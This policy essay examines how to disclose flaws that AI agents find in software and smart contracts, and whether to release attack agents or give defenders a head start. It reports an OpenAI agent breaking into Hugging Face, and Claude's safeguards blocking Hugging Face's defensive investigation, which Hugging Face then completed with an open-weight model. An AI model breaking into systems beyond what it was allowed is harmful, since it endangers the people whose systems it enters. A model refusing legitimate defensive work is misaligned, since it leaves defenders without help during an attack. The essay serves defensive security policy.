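Locks are a useful contrast to software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which would have meant replacing the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but publication was normal in his own field, computer security.

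Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse resembles the lock problem more than the software one, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

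This reason for caution applies only partly to agents that find flaws in code, since programmers can often fix them. Other parts of the argument apply more directly. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and publishing code extends it to less skilled people.

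Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that a team's paper adds little because others will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, the field can release a great deal that no team would have chosen to release alone. They would have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This objection doesn't affect the separate claim that attackers would build the tool themselves, which depends on what attackers can do.

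### What is different about autonomous agents

Happe and colleagues argue that agents also differ from older attack tools like Metasploit. Metasploit gave more people access to exploits, but its collection was fixed and its operator chose the targets. An agent decides what to try, has less predictable effects, and takes far less skill to use. Happe and colleagues accept that older tools had some of these properties, but think the combination is new.

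Happe and colleagues also consider coordinated disclosure infeasible in practice for a general agent, because its builders don't know in advance which flaws it will find. But they say the builders should still report any flaws it finds during their own tests.

Newer models can make an existing agent much more dangerous. Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito built to attack company networks, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with newer models. A later model may also get around limits built into the scaffold. Happe and colleagues therefore discuss proportionate restrictions on access, at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable safeguards exist. They recommend that researchers put defence first and control access to the offensive parts of their work.

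They recognise that restrictions have drawbacks. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. Restrictions can therefore obstruct defenders while they are responding to an attack. For similar reasons, Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, but they would keep models with strong attacking abilities closed, which leaves defenders dependent on whoever controls access.

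### Reasons builders give for open release

Many researchers have released agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends this practice, arguing that human testers are too expensive to use continuously and that many defenders can't get access to closed commercial agents. It says releasing another agent adds little risk because such tools are easy to create and others already exist. It also argues that regulators need evidence and that other researchers must be able to check the results.

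The argument about access is the strongest of these, because an organisation that can't afford any testing gains a lot from an agent it can use for free. Regulators could get their evidence from published results even if the software weren't released to everyone. The claim that release adds little risk combines two points that Shevlane and Dafoe separate. The first, that the tools are easy to create, is relevant to what attackers could do alone. The second, that other researchers have published similar tools, is partly the excuse Shevlane and Dafoe reject, and it becomes easier to make with every release.

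*Incalmo* (2025), which presents an agent that attacks networks of several computers, argues that earlier dual-use security tools have often helped defenders more than attackers, and that companies already use automated attack tools to test their networks. The agent's builders released its code so that others could reproduce the work. But people chose the targets for the earlier tools and needed more skill to run them, so the record of those tools is weaker evidence about an agent that carries out most of an attack itself.

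Open release is common but far from universal. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced agents for penetration testing.

| What the paper reported about release | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed the attack instructions but kept the full code private | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
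| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Half the papers therefore gave readers code or instructions that attackers could use directly. Happe and Cito found that 57% acknowledged the risk of misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce it, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice about attacks by AI agents. Just two papers noted that better models would make misuse of their agent more dangerous. Teams that released code or instructions were more likely to acknowledge the risk than those that didn't (70% against 44%), so open release doesn't mean a team has ignored the danger.

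The audit excludes benchmarks and systems that only write exploits, so it doesn't cover every project like A1 or EVMbench. It also records only what the papers reported, and a team may have kept its code private for security reasons without saying so.

*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for flaws in mobile applications, handles the tool and the flaws separately. Its builders released the harness, copies of 13 applications and 495 tests that check whether an agent has broken a security rule. They withheld the agents' exploits and the records of their runs. They also found 23 new flaws while building the benchmark. They reported these to the maintainers and publish test cases for them only as fixes appear. This protects users of the 13 applications while the maintainers fix the flaws, but it does not protect other applications that someone might attack with the harness.

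### When disclosure protects people

Coordinated disclosure needs somebody who can act on a private report. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help find that person or press them to answer, but can't repair the code. If nobody responds, OpenAI's policy allows publication. That can be sensible for ordinary software, because users who learn that a program is dangerous can stop using it. Publication offers much less protection when users can't withdraw their funds before an attacker exploits the flaw.

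The responsible person also needs a workable repair. A deadline can make a slow vendor hurry, but it doesn't help when no repair is possible. Existing policies already make exceptions when a repair is hard to produce. Project Zero allowed more time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable when the repair requires changing a technical standard.

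Users must then receive the repair, which can take longer than writing it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes a delay between a supplier fixing a component and the companies that build products with it passing the fix on to users. Publishing the flaw as soon as the supplier finishes would expose everyone who uses those products. Automatic updates help users install the fix sooner, but only once the product's maker releases it.

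Finally, the flaw must be likely to stay secret long enough to complete these steps. A private warning is valuable when others would take a long time to rediscover the flaw, because the vendor can work on a repair before attackers know about it. The sooner others are likely to find it, the less a long private period protects users, and the vendor may have to disable the affected feature before a full repair is ready. But fast rediscovery doesn't make publication safe if nobody can repair the flaw, as can happen with smart contracts.

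These conditions are harder to judge for a general flaw-finding tool, because they have to hold for the many programs it could be used on. The same release may help a browser maker that ships automatic updates and endanger the users of an abandoned program. When many people can run the tool, others also rediscover a privately reported flaw sooner, which leaves every vendor less time to respond.

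## Do those rules work for contracts that cannot easily be patched?

Live contracts often don't meet the conditions that make coordinated disclosure work. There may be nobody to tell and no way to install a patch, other contracts may contain the same faulty code, and anyone watching a public blockchain can see a repair. People who maintain cryptocurrencies faced most of these problems long before AI agents could find flaws, so their experience gives some evidence of which disclosure rules for ordinary software still work.

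### When nobody answers

When Xiao and colleagues found two zero-days in October 2025, they could not reach the developers in either case. One flaw was in a contract for a token that pays its holders a share of every transaction. Its developers never replied, so the researchers turned to SEAL (Security Alliance), a non-profit that helps crypto projects during attacks. An anonymous white-hat, working independently, rescued the assets first. The other flaw was in a service that lets anyone launch a token. The researchers found no way to contact its developer, and four days later an attacker took about $1,000 in trading fees.

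Private reporting did not protect users' money in either case. The first contract's users got theirs back because a capable stranger happened to be honest, but the second contract's users did not. Two small cases prove little, but someone else found the flaw both times, so the researchers could not have relied on secrecy for long.

A shorter deadline would not have helped, because there was nobody to meet it. Anthropic now aims to take a report to an outside coordinator if it goes unanswered for 15 days, but the theft happened well before that. A public warning might have reached some users of the second contract, but it would also have shown thieves where to look, and they probably follow such news more closely than the holders of an obscure token.

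Private reports can work when a project has an active team. *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies* describes how Fields reported a critical flaw in Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split off from Bitcoin, on 25 April 2018. The developers fixed it without incident and made it public 12 days later. Fields reported it anonymously, partly out of concern for his safety, since the flaw could have ruined a currency worth billions of dollars. Even this project had not published an encryption key for confidential reports.

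A team that answers may still respond badly. In July 2017, researchers told the developers of IOTA, another cryptocurrency, about a weakness in its cryptography. The developers patched it the next month, but they also played down the danger and threatened the researchers with lawsuits. A team that owns a large share of its own currency loses money when bad news gets out. An anonymous developer of a small contract might also use a working proof to rob the users and blame an outsider. A finder who can't identify the developer may do better to describe the danger first and send the proof only after the developer has shown that they have some control over the contract.

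### When there is no patch

If nobody can change a contract's code, fixing a flaw means deploying a corrected contract and moving the assets into it. Users may be able to withdraw their own money, or an administrator may be able to move it for them. Otherwise, the only way to get the assets out is to exploit the flaw.

The people who run a blockchain can, in principle, agree to rewrite its record, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund held about 15% of all ether, and security researchers had raised concerns about it before the theft. A minority objected that the code's rules should be final, and the dispute split Ethereum into two currencies. In November 2017, a user apparently disabled by accident some code that 584 wallets made with the company Parity's software depended on, which froze $152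 million. Nobody reversed the damage. The frozen money was only about 0.5% of all ether, so most people had little reason to risk another split. Users of a small token have no realistic hope of such a rescue.

An emergency pause switch is a more practical remedy if the developer has built one in. It can stop withdrawals, trades or the whole service, which gives the team time to move assets or install new code. It works best after a private report, before anyone has attacked. It can also limit a theft that takes many transactions, but if a thief can empty the contract in one transaction, the team will usually be too late.

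The switch also creates risks. A dishonest administrator, or a thief who steals the administrator's key, can shut the service down. A pause can also trap honest users' money. In a lending service, it may stop borrowers from adding to their deposits while prices fall, so that they lose their deposits when the service restarts. Bitcoin once had a system that let trusted people send warnings to every user, but its developers abandoned it over concerns about who should control it and whether attackers could take it over. IOTA's operators shut down their whole network for several weeks in early 2020 to prevent thefts from a faulty wallet program. They could do this only because they controlled the network, and many users of decentralised finance want to avoid that kind of control.

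### What to tell the public

When a team can't repair a contract quickly, it may have to warn users before the flaw is fixed. Balancer did this on 22 August 2023, after receiving a report of a serious flaw in some of its pools, the contracts in which users deposit tokens for others to trade. It paused the pools it could, listed the others and told users to withdraw, but did not describe the flaw. Most of the money originally at risk was safe by 27 August, when an attacker took between $900,000 and about $2 million, depending on the estimate, from pools that still held money.

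The warning may have helped the attacker find the flaw, but there is no way to know. Issuing it was still probably the right decision, because any user could withdraw in minutes and keeping quiet would have left far more money exposed. The people who lost money were those who missed the announcement or couldn't act on it in time.

thirdweb, a company that supplies ready-made contracts to developers, had a harder problem. On 20 November 2023 it learned of a flaw connected with a widely used open-source library, and on 4 December it published a warning. It listed the affected types of contract and told their owners to lock them, record who held what and move users to a replacement. It did not name the library. This gave thirdweb's customers clear instructions, but other developers who used the library couldn't tell whether their own contracts were at risk. Within days, other security teams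 had worked out the problem and published an explanation, and attackers had begun to exploit vulnerable contracts.

Partial disclosure delays attackers only while the withheld details are hard to work out. In 2023, a skilled person had to study the listed contracts to find what they had in common. An AI agent can now do much of that work, so a warning like thirdweb's might protect other projects for less time. The same applies to Balancer's list of pools, although its users needed less time to act.

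In the Nomad theft of August 2022, a flaw became widely known before anyone could respond. Nomad was a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Once the first attack was visible on the blockchain, other people could repeat it without understanding the flaw. More than 300 addresses drained over $186 million, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* (2024). Some of these addresses belonged to white-hat hackers who were trying to protect the money, and the project recovered $38.8 million from them, or about 21%.

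Parity's users fared better in an earlier case. In July 2017, an attacker stole about $30 million from three wallets made with its software. Parity noticed the theft in progress and published an alert when anyone who knew how could still take another $150 million. A group of white-hat hackers took custody of much of that money and later returned it.

| Case | What the public learned | What people could do | Result |
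|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, July 2017 | That a theft was in progress | Move their money or rescue other people's | About $30 million stolen, much of the rest rescued |
| Nomad, August 2022 | The attack itself | Copy it, to steal or to rescue | Over $186 million drained, $38.8 million recovered from white-hats |
| Balancer, August 2023 | Which pools were at risk | Withdraw | Most of the money safe, about $0.9–2 million stolen |
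| thirdweb, December 2023 | Which types of contract were at risk | Owners could lock and replace them | Many owners warned, some contracts attacked within days |

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much the wording mattered, but they do suggest what a useful warning contains. Balancer's users needed to know where their money was at risk and how to withdraw it, but not how the attack worked. A warning helps much less when readers can't act on it or can't tell whether it applies to them.

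### Copies, and repairs that reveal the flaw

Warning everyone affected by a flaw is difficult when many projects have copied the same code. In 2017, researchers found serious flaws in the software for Zcoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. Some of the flaws came from a library that its inventors had published as an experiment, with a warning that it contained mistakes. More than 1,600 public code repositories included exact copies of it. The researchers couldn't warn that many people and expect the flaws to stay secret, so they narrowed the list to fewer than ten actual currencies and decided that four besides Zcoin were trustworthy enough to warn.

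None of the projects had a clear process for receiving such reports, and competition kept them from coordinating their repairs. The first project to install a patch would reveal the flaw to anyone who compared its old and new code. An attacker exploited one currency in this way, and others attacked Zcoin itself because users had not adopted its patch fast enough.

The developers of Monero, another privacy-focused currency, protected their own users first. In 2017 they prepared a patch within three days and gave it privately to exchanges and to the groups that process transactions, without revealing its real purpose. Once Monero was safe, they privately warned the developers of other currencies that used the same design. Almost immediately, somebody exploited the flaw in one of those currencies, Bytecoin, and created 693 million coins. The timing suggests that the warning may have leaked or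 that Monero's patch may have revealed the flaw, but the person responsible remains unknown.

Other teams have hidden repairs more thoroughly. In March 2018, Zcash's developers found a flaw that would have let someone create coins without detection. They included the fix in a scheduled upgrade about 240 days later, invented a cover story for removing some sensitive data from their website, and told the public in February 2019. Later in 2018, Bitcoin's developers said an urgent patch prevented crashes, but did not say that it also closed a way to create coins. These deceptions gave users time to update, but they also give users reason to doubt the same developers' later reassurances.

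A smart contract team usually can't hide a repair this well, because the new code appears on the blockchain, where anyone can compare it with the old code. Silvanovich assumes that attackers using language models need no time to turn a software patch into an attack, and a repaired contract likewise gives them both versions to work from. The repair therefore has much the same effect on every unrepaired copy as full disclosure.

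To see how a team might decide whether to wait, suppose ten contracts share a flaw. The largest holds $50 million and has a team that can repair it today. The other nine hold $2 million each, but only three of their teams can be reached, and those three need time to prepare. Assume there is a 2% chance each day that a thief finds the flaw independently, and that thieves will empty every unrepaired copy as soon as the first repair appears.

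If the largest contract's team waits two weeks, a thief has about a 25% chance of finding the flaw first, which makes the expected loss from that contract $12.3 million. Waiting gives the three other teams a 75% chance of saving their $6 million, which is worth only $4.5 million on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other teams can be ready in about five days, so that all the teams can install their repairs at the same time.

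This calculation counts only money, and it favours large services with responsive teams over small ones without them. The six teams that nobody can reach lose everything in either case, unless their users see a warning or a white-hat takes the assets first. The largest team could also pause its contract while the others prepare, though an unexplained pause might make attackers suspicious.

### Taking the money in order to save it

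On the blockchain, a white-hat rescue can look exactly like theft, since the rescuer also takes other people's assets without asking. The two differ in what the person intends and does next, which no court or user can see at the time.

The law varies by country and circumstance. In many places, only the police or another authority may seize property to protect it, while elsewhere a person who could prevent a crime may have a duty to intervene. Doing nothing is also risky for the finder, because if someone else later exploits the flaw, records showing that the finder knew about it could make the finder a suspect.

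The moral argument for a rescue is strongest when a theft is already happening, because the owners will almost certainly lose the money otherwise. It is weaker when a researcher has only found a flaw that somebody might use one day. The owners haven't agreed to the rescue, and an error could lose or freeze their assets. A transaction usually waits in public before the blockchain accepts it, so an observer might copy the rescue and take the money first. If the rescue succeeds, the rescuer has to keep a large sum safe and work out who owns it.

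SEAL's safe-harbour agreement is meant to secure permission in advance. According to Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor*, the group began the project because white-hats stood by during the Nomad theft, fearing legal trouble. The $38.8 million recovered from Nomad shows that some white-hats did act, but the lack of legal protection may well have stopped others.

A service that joins makes a public offer to anyone who follows its terms. The offer lists the contracts it covers, the addresses to which rescuers must send the assets, the reward, and whether rescuers have to identify themselves. Nobody needs to sign anything during the emergency. According to Security Alliance's adoption guide, the service must beforehand register the agreement on the blockchain and change its terms of use. The change is needed because most of the money belongs to users, who would otherwise not be party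 to the agreement. If users govern the service by voting, they also have to approve the agreement.

Rescuers must return the assets within 72 hours. The standard reward is 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million, and a legal defence fund covers eligible researchers' fees, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor*. Services can choose other terms. Lido, which lets people earn rewards on their ether, also pays 10% but caps the payment at $2 million.

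The limit means that rescuers earn a smaller share of the money they save in the largest rescues. Someone who saves $5 million under the standard terms earns $500,000, or 10%, but someone who saves $100 million earns $1 million, or 1%. A higher limit would attract more rescuers, but it would also tempt people to stage an attack from one account and a rescue from another. The agreement excludes anyone involved in the original attack, but their involvement may be hard to prove. Security Alliance therefore recommends that services pay no more for a rescue than for an ordinary report of a flaw.

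Uptake is good among large services and poor elsewhere. Security Alliance counts 29 services that have joined, including the exchanges Uniswap and Balancer, with more than $20 billion in assets between them. That would be about a third of all money in DeFi in early December 2026, though the $20 billion may date from when prices were higher. DeFi has far more than 29 services, and a contract whose developer has disappeared can't join.

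The agreement also applies only when an attack is in progress or imminent. Security Alliance says that flaws found before then should go through ordinary disclosure. This limit prevents people from seizing assets whenever they believe a contract is unsafe. But even if the developers in the two SCONE-bench cases had joined, the agreement would not have covered a rescue when the agents found the flaws. A rescuer has time to act during a theft that lasts for hours, as Nomad's did, but a theft that takes a single transaction may be over before the agreement applies.

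Adopting the agreement is riskier than Security Alliance says. It sees little or no risk, because without a rescuer the thief would take everything. But a rescuer might misjudge an unusual transaction and seize assets that nobody was attacking. A service can promise not to sue a rescuer, but that promise doesn't bind prosecutors and may not bind all of its users. The legal defence fund would be unnecessary if the agreement removed all the risk.

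SEAL also runs SEAL 911, an emergency contact service for people who discover an attack. SEAL says the service and other white-hats have helped recover more than $150 million from live attacks. That is useful, but DeFi lost over four times as much to exploits in 2025 alone. The number of calls that ended without a recovery would be a better guide to what a finder can expect from the service.

Bug bounty programmes deal with flaws before an attack starts. Most pay only for flaws in contracts on a published list, require finders to test on a simulated copy, and forbid them to publish a flaw before it is repaired. These conditions are sensible when the project intends to act, but if it doesn't, a finder who publishes a warning or rescues the money may lose the reward. Some projects also pay in their own tokens, which can fall in value as soon as the flaw becomes known.

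Lido has a bounty programme and a safe-harbour agreement, so a researcher who finds a flaw knows what to do before and during an attack. Abandoned contracts have neither, so someone who finds a flaw in one has no reward to claim, no permission to rescue the assets, and possibly no one to tell.

### Hundreds of flaws at once

An agent can produce these problems faster than people can solve them. Xiao and colleagues searched only tokens with at least $1,000 available for trading, which cut the list from 23,500 contracts to 2,849. If their agents had found flaws at the same rate in all 23,500, the researchers would have had about 16 to report, for less than $30,000 in model costs. The excluded contracts would have held little money, but newer models would probably find more flaws in them. A search across several blockchains could easily find hundreds of flaws.

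Such a backlog can develop even when most projects have maintainers. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. In DeFi, many developers would be harder to reach, and few people help with emergencies. In an undated post supporting SEAL, the audit firm Sigma Prime wrote that most of the people working on it were unpaid.

The order in which a team handles the flaws can matter more than its deadline. Suppose an agent finds 200 flaws and the team can get five contracts repaired or emptied each day, so the work takes 40 days. Suppose also that thieves have a 1% chance each day of finding any given flaw that remains. If the team handles the contracts in random order, thieves will reach about 36 of them first, and users can expect to lose about 18% of the money. If 20 of the contracts hold 90% of the money and the team deals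 with those first, the expected loss falls to about 4%.

Real thieves also prefer rich contracts, which makes it even more important to deal with those first. But this leaves users with small savings until last, and the most valuable contracts may take longest to repair. A team should also group contracts that share code, because repairing one could reveal the flaw in all the others. It may be better to delay the first repair for a few days and fix the group together than to spend 40 days repairing the copies one by one.

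The full list is more dangerous than a report about one flaw, because a thief who steals it can rob hundreds of contracts instead of one. Sending it to a platform or a large group of volunteers gives more people a chance to leak or use it. The finder can reduce that risk by giving each helper only the cases they are working on, though somebody still has to see enough of the list to spot shared code.

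Announcing the number of flaws would also be unwise while they can still be exploited. If a team says that its agent found 200 flaws in recently launched tokens on one blockchain, it tells thieves that a similar search will be profitable. A team that can't handle the results may therefore do more good by searching fewer contracts, starting with those whose developers it can reach.

### Announcing a flaw without its details

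In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a related problem that put many more people at risk. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to make public. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the weaknesses but did not name the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and urged people to move to newer, unaffected standards.

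There is good reason to withhold the details, because publishing them now would help attackers well before most defenders were ready. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably need longer. Anthropic did publish details in July, when the danger was lower, of attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one of them in a deliberately weakened form. It did so because the attacks did not affect any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

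If the weaknesses affected cryptocurrencies, they would be especially hard to repair. Bitcoin uses a digital signature to check that the owner of some coins has approved a payment. If an attacker could work out the secret key behind a signature, the network couldn't tell the attacker from the owner. The network would have to agree to support a safer kind of key, and owners would then have to move their coins to it before an attacker took them. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about two million bitcoins are in wallets that expose the information such an attacker would start from, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has broken bitcoin's cryptography.

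The news still moved prices. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that their joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries a significant threat. That evening Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told followers to assume that two very common types of cryptography were affected, including the type bitcoin uses. Bitcoin then fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to $50,900, according to Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026). CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reports nearly the same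 fall and links it to the NSA's warning.

*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in total value in 24 hours. That is more than twenty times the total of all DeFi thefts that DefiLlama has recorded. Unlike a theft, a fall in price leaves owners with their coins, and the price may recover, but people who had to sell that week lost money.

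The announcement was only one cause. Many traders had borrowed money to bet on rising prices, and exchanges closed their positions automatically as prices fell. 凤凰网 reports $4.48 billion of such forced closures in one 24-hour period. Bitcoin had also been falling since early September. It lost about 25% in the week of the announcement and more than 40% over three months, so it had already dropped by roughly a fifth before that week.

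Sabin argues that the lack of detail made things worse because prominent people offered their own alarming guesses. The timing supports this, since the companies' explanation came three days after the government's warning. By then, an explanation that did not mention bitcoin could do little to reassure its owners. When it came out, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

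Saying more would also have been risky, because each system the companies declared safe would have narrowed the search for anyone trying to repeat the discovery. But they could have published their statement at the same time as the government's warning, so that people didn't spend three days guessing who had found what and how urgent it was. Outside experts who had seen the details could also have confirmed the level of danger. One suitable group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had just launched in late November amid rumours about AI and encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Its 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected.

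A team that discloses an unrepaired flaw in a DeFi service could cause a similar panic on a smaller scale. If it says only that a large lending service is unsafe, users may withdraw from several sound ones. If it names the service, the first users to leave get their money, but the rest may be unable to withdraw because the service has lent theirs out. Balancer's warning avoided much of this confusion by listing the affected pools. The December announcement asked people to adopt new standards, which a company can do for its own systems but a bitcoin owner can't do alone.

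Anyone who knows about such an announcement in advance can also profit by betting that the price will fall. A finder could do this without stealing from the contract, and so could a developer or volunteer who received the private report. Rules for coordinated disclosure in DeFi should therefore forbid trading on an unpublished flaw as well as exploiting it, although an anonymous trader would be hard to catch.

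## Can defenders be given the tools first?

The builder of a flaw-finding tool can also take a middle course between publishing it and keeping it secret, by letting defenders use it first or by setting conditions for its use that a thief would struggle to meet. AI companies tried several versions of this in 2026, mostly with models. A company runs its best model on its own computers, so it can cut off any user. The builders of a scaffold like A1 would have to run it for users in the same way to keep that control, because they can't cut off someone who has a copy.

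### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the programme.

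*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic chose organisations by how much harm an attack on their code could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also offered the search tools it had built for the project to trusted security teams that asked. The builders of a DeFi scaffold could likewise offer it to trusted security teams on request.

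A head start gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can search for them with the same model. Meanwhile, everyone else goes without the model, and its developer earns less from it. The time is wasted if defenders can't use it to make repairs, and Anthropic found that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, at least a thousand times as many as had access.

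The 100-million-person test suits power companies and operating systems better than DeFi, where a service can hold billions of dollars for far fewer users. None of the named launch partners was a DeFi service. Protos' *Secret Claude model 'better than all but the most skilled humans'* objected in April that crypto was left out despite being particularly vulnerable, because much of its code is hard or impossible to change. The worry is reasonable, but early access would help least with contracts that can't be changed, since finding a flaw in one protects users only if they can withdraw their money.

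A crypto company joined later. Payward (2026), the parent of the exchange Kraken, announced on 17 August that it had access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It planned to scan all its own systems and report any flaws in shared open-source code to its maintainers. DeFi services that use the same code could benefit, although Kraken itself is a company-run exchange, not a DeFi service. No DeFi service or specialist contract auditor appears to have announced early access, though one could be among the partners Anthropic hasn't named.

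Payward's co-chief executive, Arjun Sethi, welcomed the model as a way to end defenders' old disadvantage of having to find every flaw when an attacker needs only one. Whether it does depends on who else has the model.

### The case for a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models that question as a game with three players. An AI company moves first and chooses a window, the number of weeks for which only defenders can use its new model. A window of zero means immediate public release. The company can instead choose an embargo, in which case neither side gets the model. A defender and an attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 weeks.

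Each side attempts one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each week of attack costs the defender one unit of damage per fully exposed flaw, and less as more users install the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The company's payoff is:

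- Defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from attackers)

Defender's welfare here is the damage suffered, counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for each step the defender takes.

A better model raises both sides' weekly chances of success. For example, an attacker who knows of a flaw has an estimated 14% chance each week of turning it into an exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. A defender's weekly chance of writing a patch rises from 24% to 31%. A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average. The table adds up these average times for each side's work on one flaw, ignoring the attacker's option of studying the patch.

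| Policy for Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Embargo | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Head start for the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Under both public release and embargo, the attacker finishes first on average because the defender has more steps to complete. The defender finishes first on average only when given a head start. In the full model, when both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides get faster but the defender is no better off.

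The company does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start when there are two flaws and a 12-week head start when there is one. With two flaws, the 24-week head start gives the defender 3.48 units more than immediate release would, and attacks fall by about a fifth. The company loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 units in total. It would lose twice as much under an embargo, which would also leave the defender with the old model.

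The 24 weeks should not be taken literally. There are no public data on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from a range of values that put the best window between zero and the maximum in an artificial example. A higher cost shortens the window. For Mythos Preview, some head start was best at every cost they examined, so that finding is more robust than the number of weeks.

The success rates are also educated guesses. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark scores. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates by as much as the estimates differed, a head start for defenders was still best in 80 to 95% of cases, depending on the model released. But because all five estimates came from one model, they may share errors, so the differences between them probably understate the uncertainty.

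Two further assumptions matter more for policy. The first is that attackers stay on the previous AI model for the whole window, which requires that nobody leaks access and no rival releases an equally good model. Open-weight models are about half a year behind, so a 24-week window would end only shortly before attackers could expect a substitute. The second is that there is a single defender, who always gets access and always tries to fix the flaw.

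### Races that a thief can win only once

If a developer can replace a smart contract's code, the repair protects every user at once, without the nine weeks that users take to install a software patch. But a thief can empty a contract in one attack, so a late repair usually saves nothing. In the game, a late patch still prevents some of the damage because it builds up week by week.

Under the same estimated success rates, for one flaw in a contract that its developer can repair, the defender finishes in time in about 31% of cases after immediate public release, 42% under an embargo, and 55% while a head start lasts. The ranking is unchanged, but even with a head start the defender is too late in almost half of cases.

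These odds also bear on the complaint that head starts are unfair to small projects. A project without early access has only the old model during the head start, but so do thieves, so its odds in that period are the same as under an embargo. It is worse off than competitors with access, but better off than if the model were released to everyone immediately. This holds only if thieves are shut out, and only until general release, when any flaw the project hasn't found becomes easier to exploit. A company running a head start should therefore admit smaller defenders in stages before general release, so that they get the model before thieves do.

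A contract that nobody maintains has no chance of being fixed before it is exploited under any of the three policies. For its users, a head start for defenders is only a temporary embargo, which on these figures delays the average exploit from about 7 weeks to 12. The delay helps them only if someone tells them to withdraw or a white-hat has the right to move the assets.

The timescale is different too. Landolt and colleagues use weekly steps and patching speeds from ordinary software companies, whereas SCONE-bench gave agents an hour to find and exploit a flaw. An active DeFi team with a tested upgrade procedure might need only a few days' head start with a new tool, but even a year would be too short for an abandoned contract.

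### Scanning without handing over the tool

A builder can reach many more defenders by running the tool for them. In a hosted scanner, users submit code and get back a list of flaws, but they cannot give the model other instructions. In August, Anthropic began running scans in its Claude Security product on Mythos 5, and any customer with a Claude Enterprise plan could use them (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Each finding includes a type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack.

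OpenAI similarly said, when it announced EVMbench, that it was expanding a private trial of Aardvark, its security research agent, and working with maintainers to scan widely used open-source projects for free. Paradigm's online auditing agent already applies the idea to smart contracts.

A hosted scanner keeps the software and the model private, and its builder can improve or withdraw it at any time. The builder has to pay for the computing or charge users for it. This need not be much for simple contracts, since Xiao and colleagues spent $1.22 on each one in 2025. Staff to answer questions and investigate misuse are likely to cost more, and two academics might not want to take on that responsibility. The host also accumulates a list of unrepaired flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

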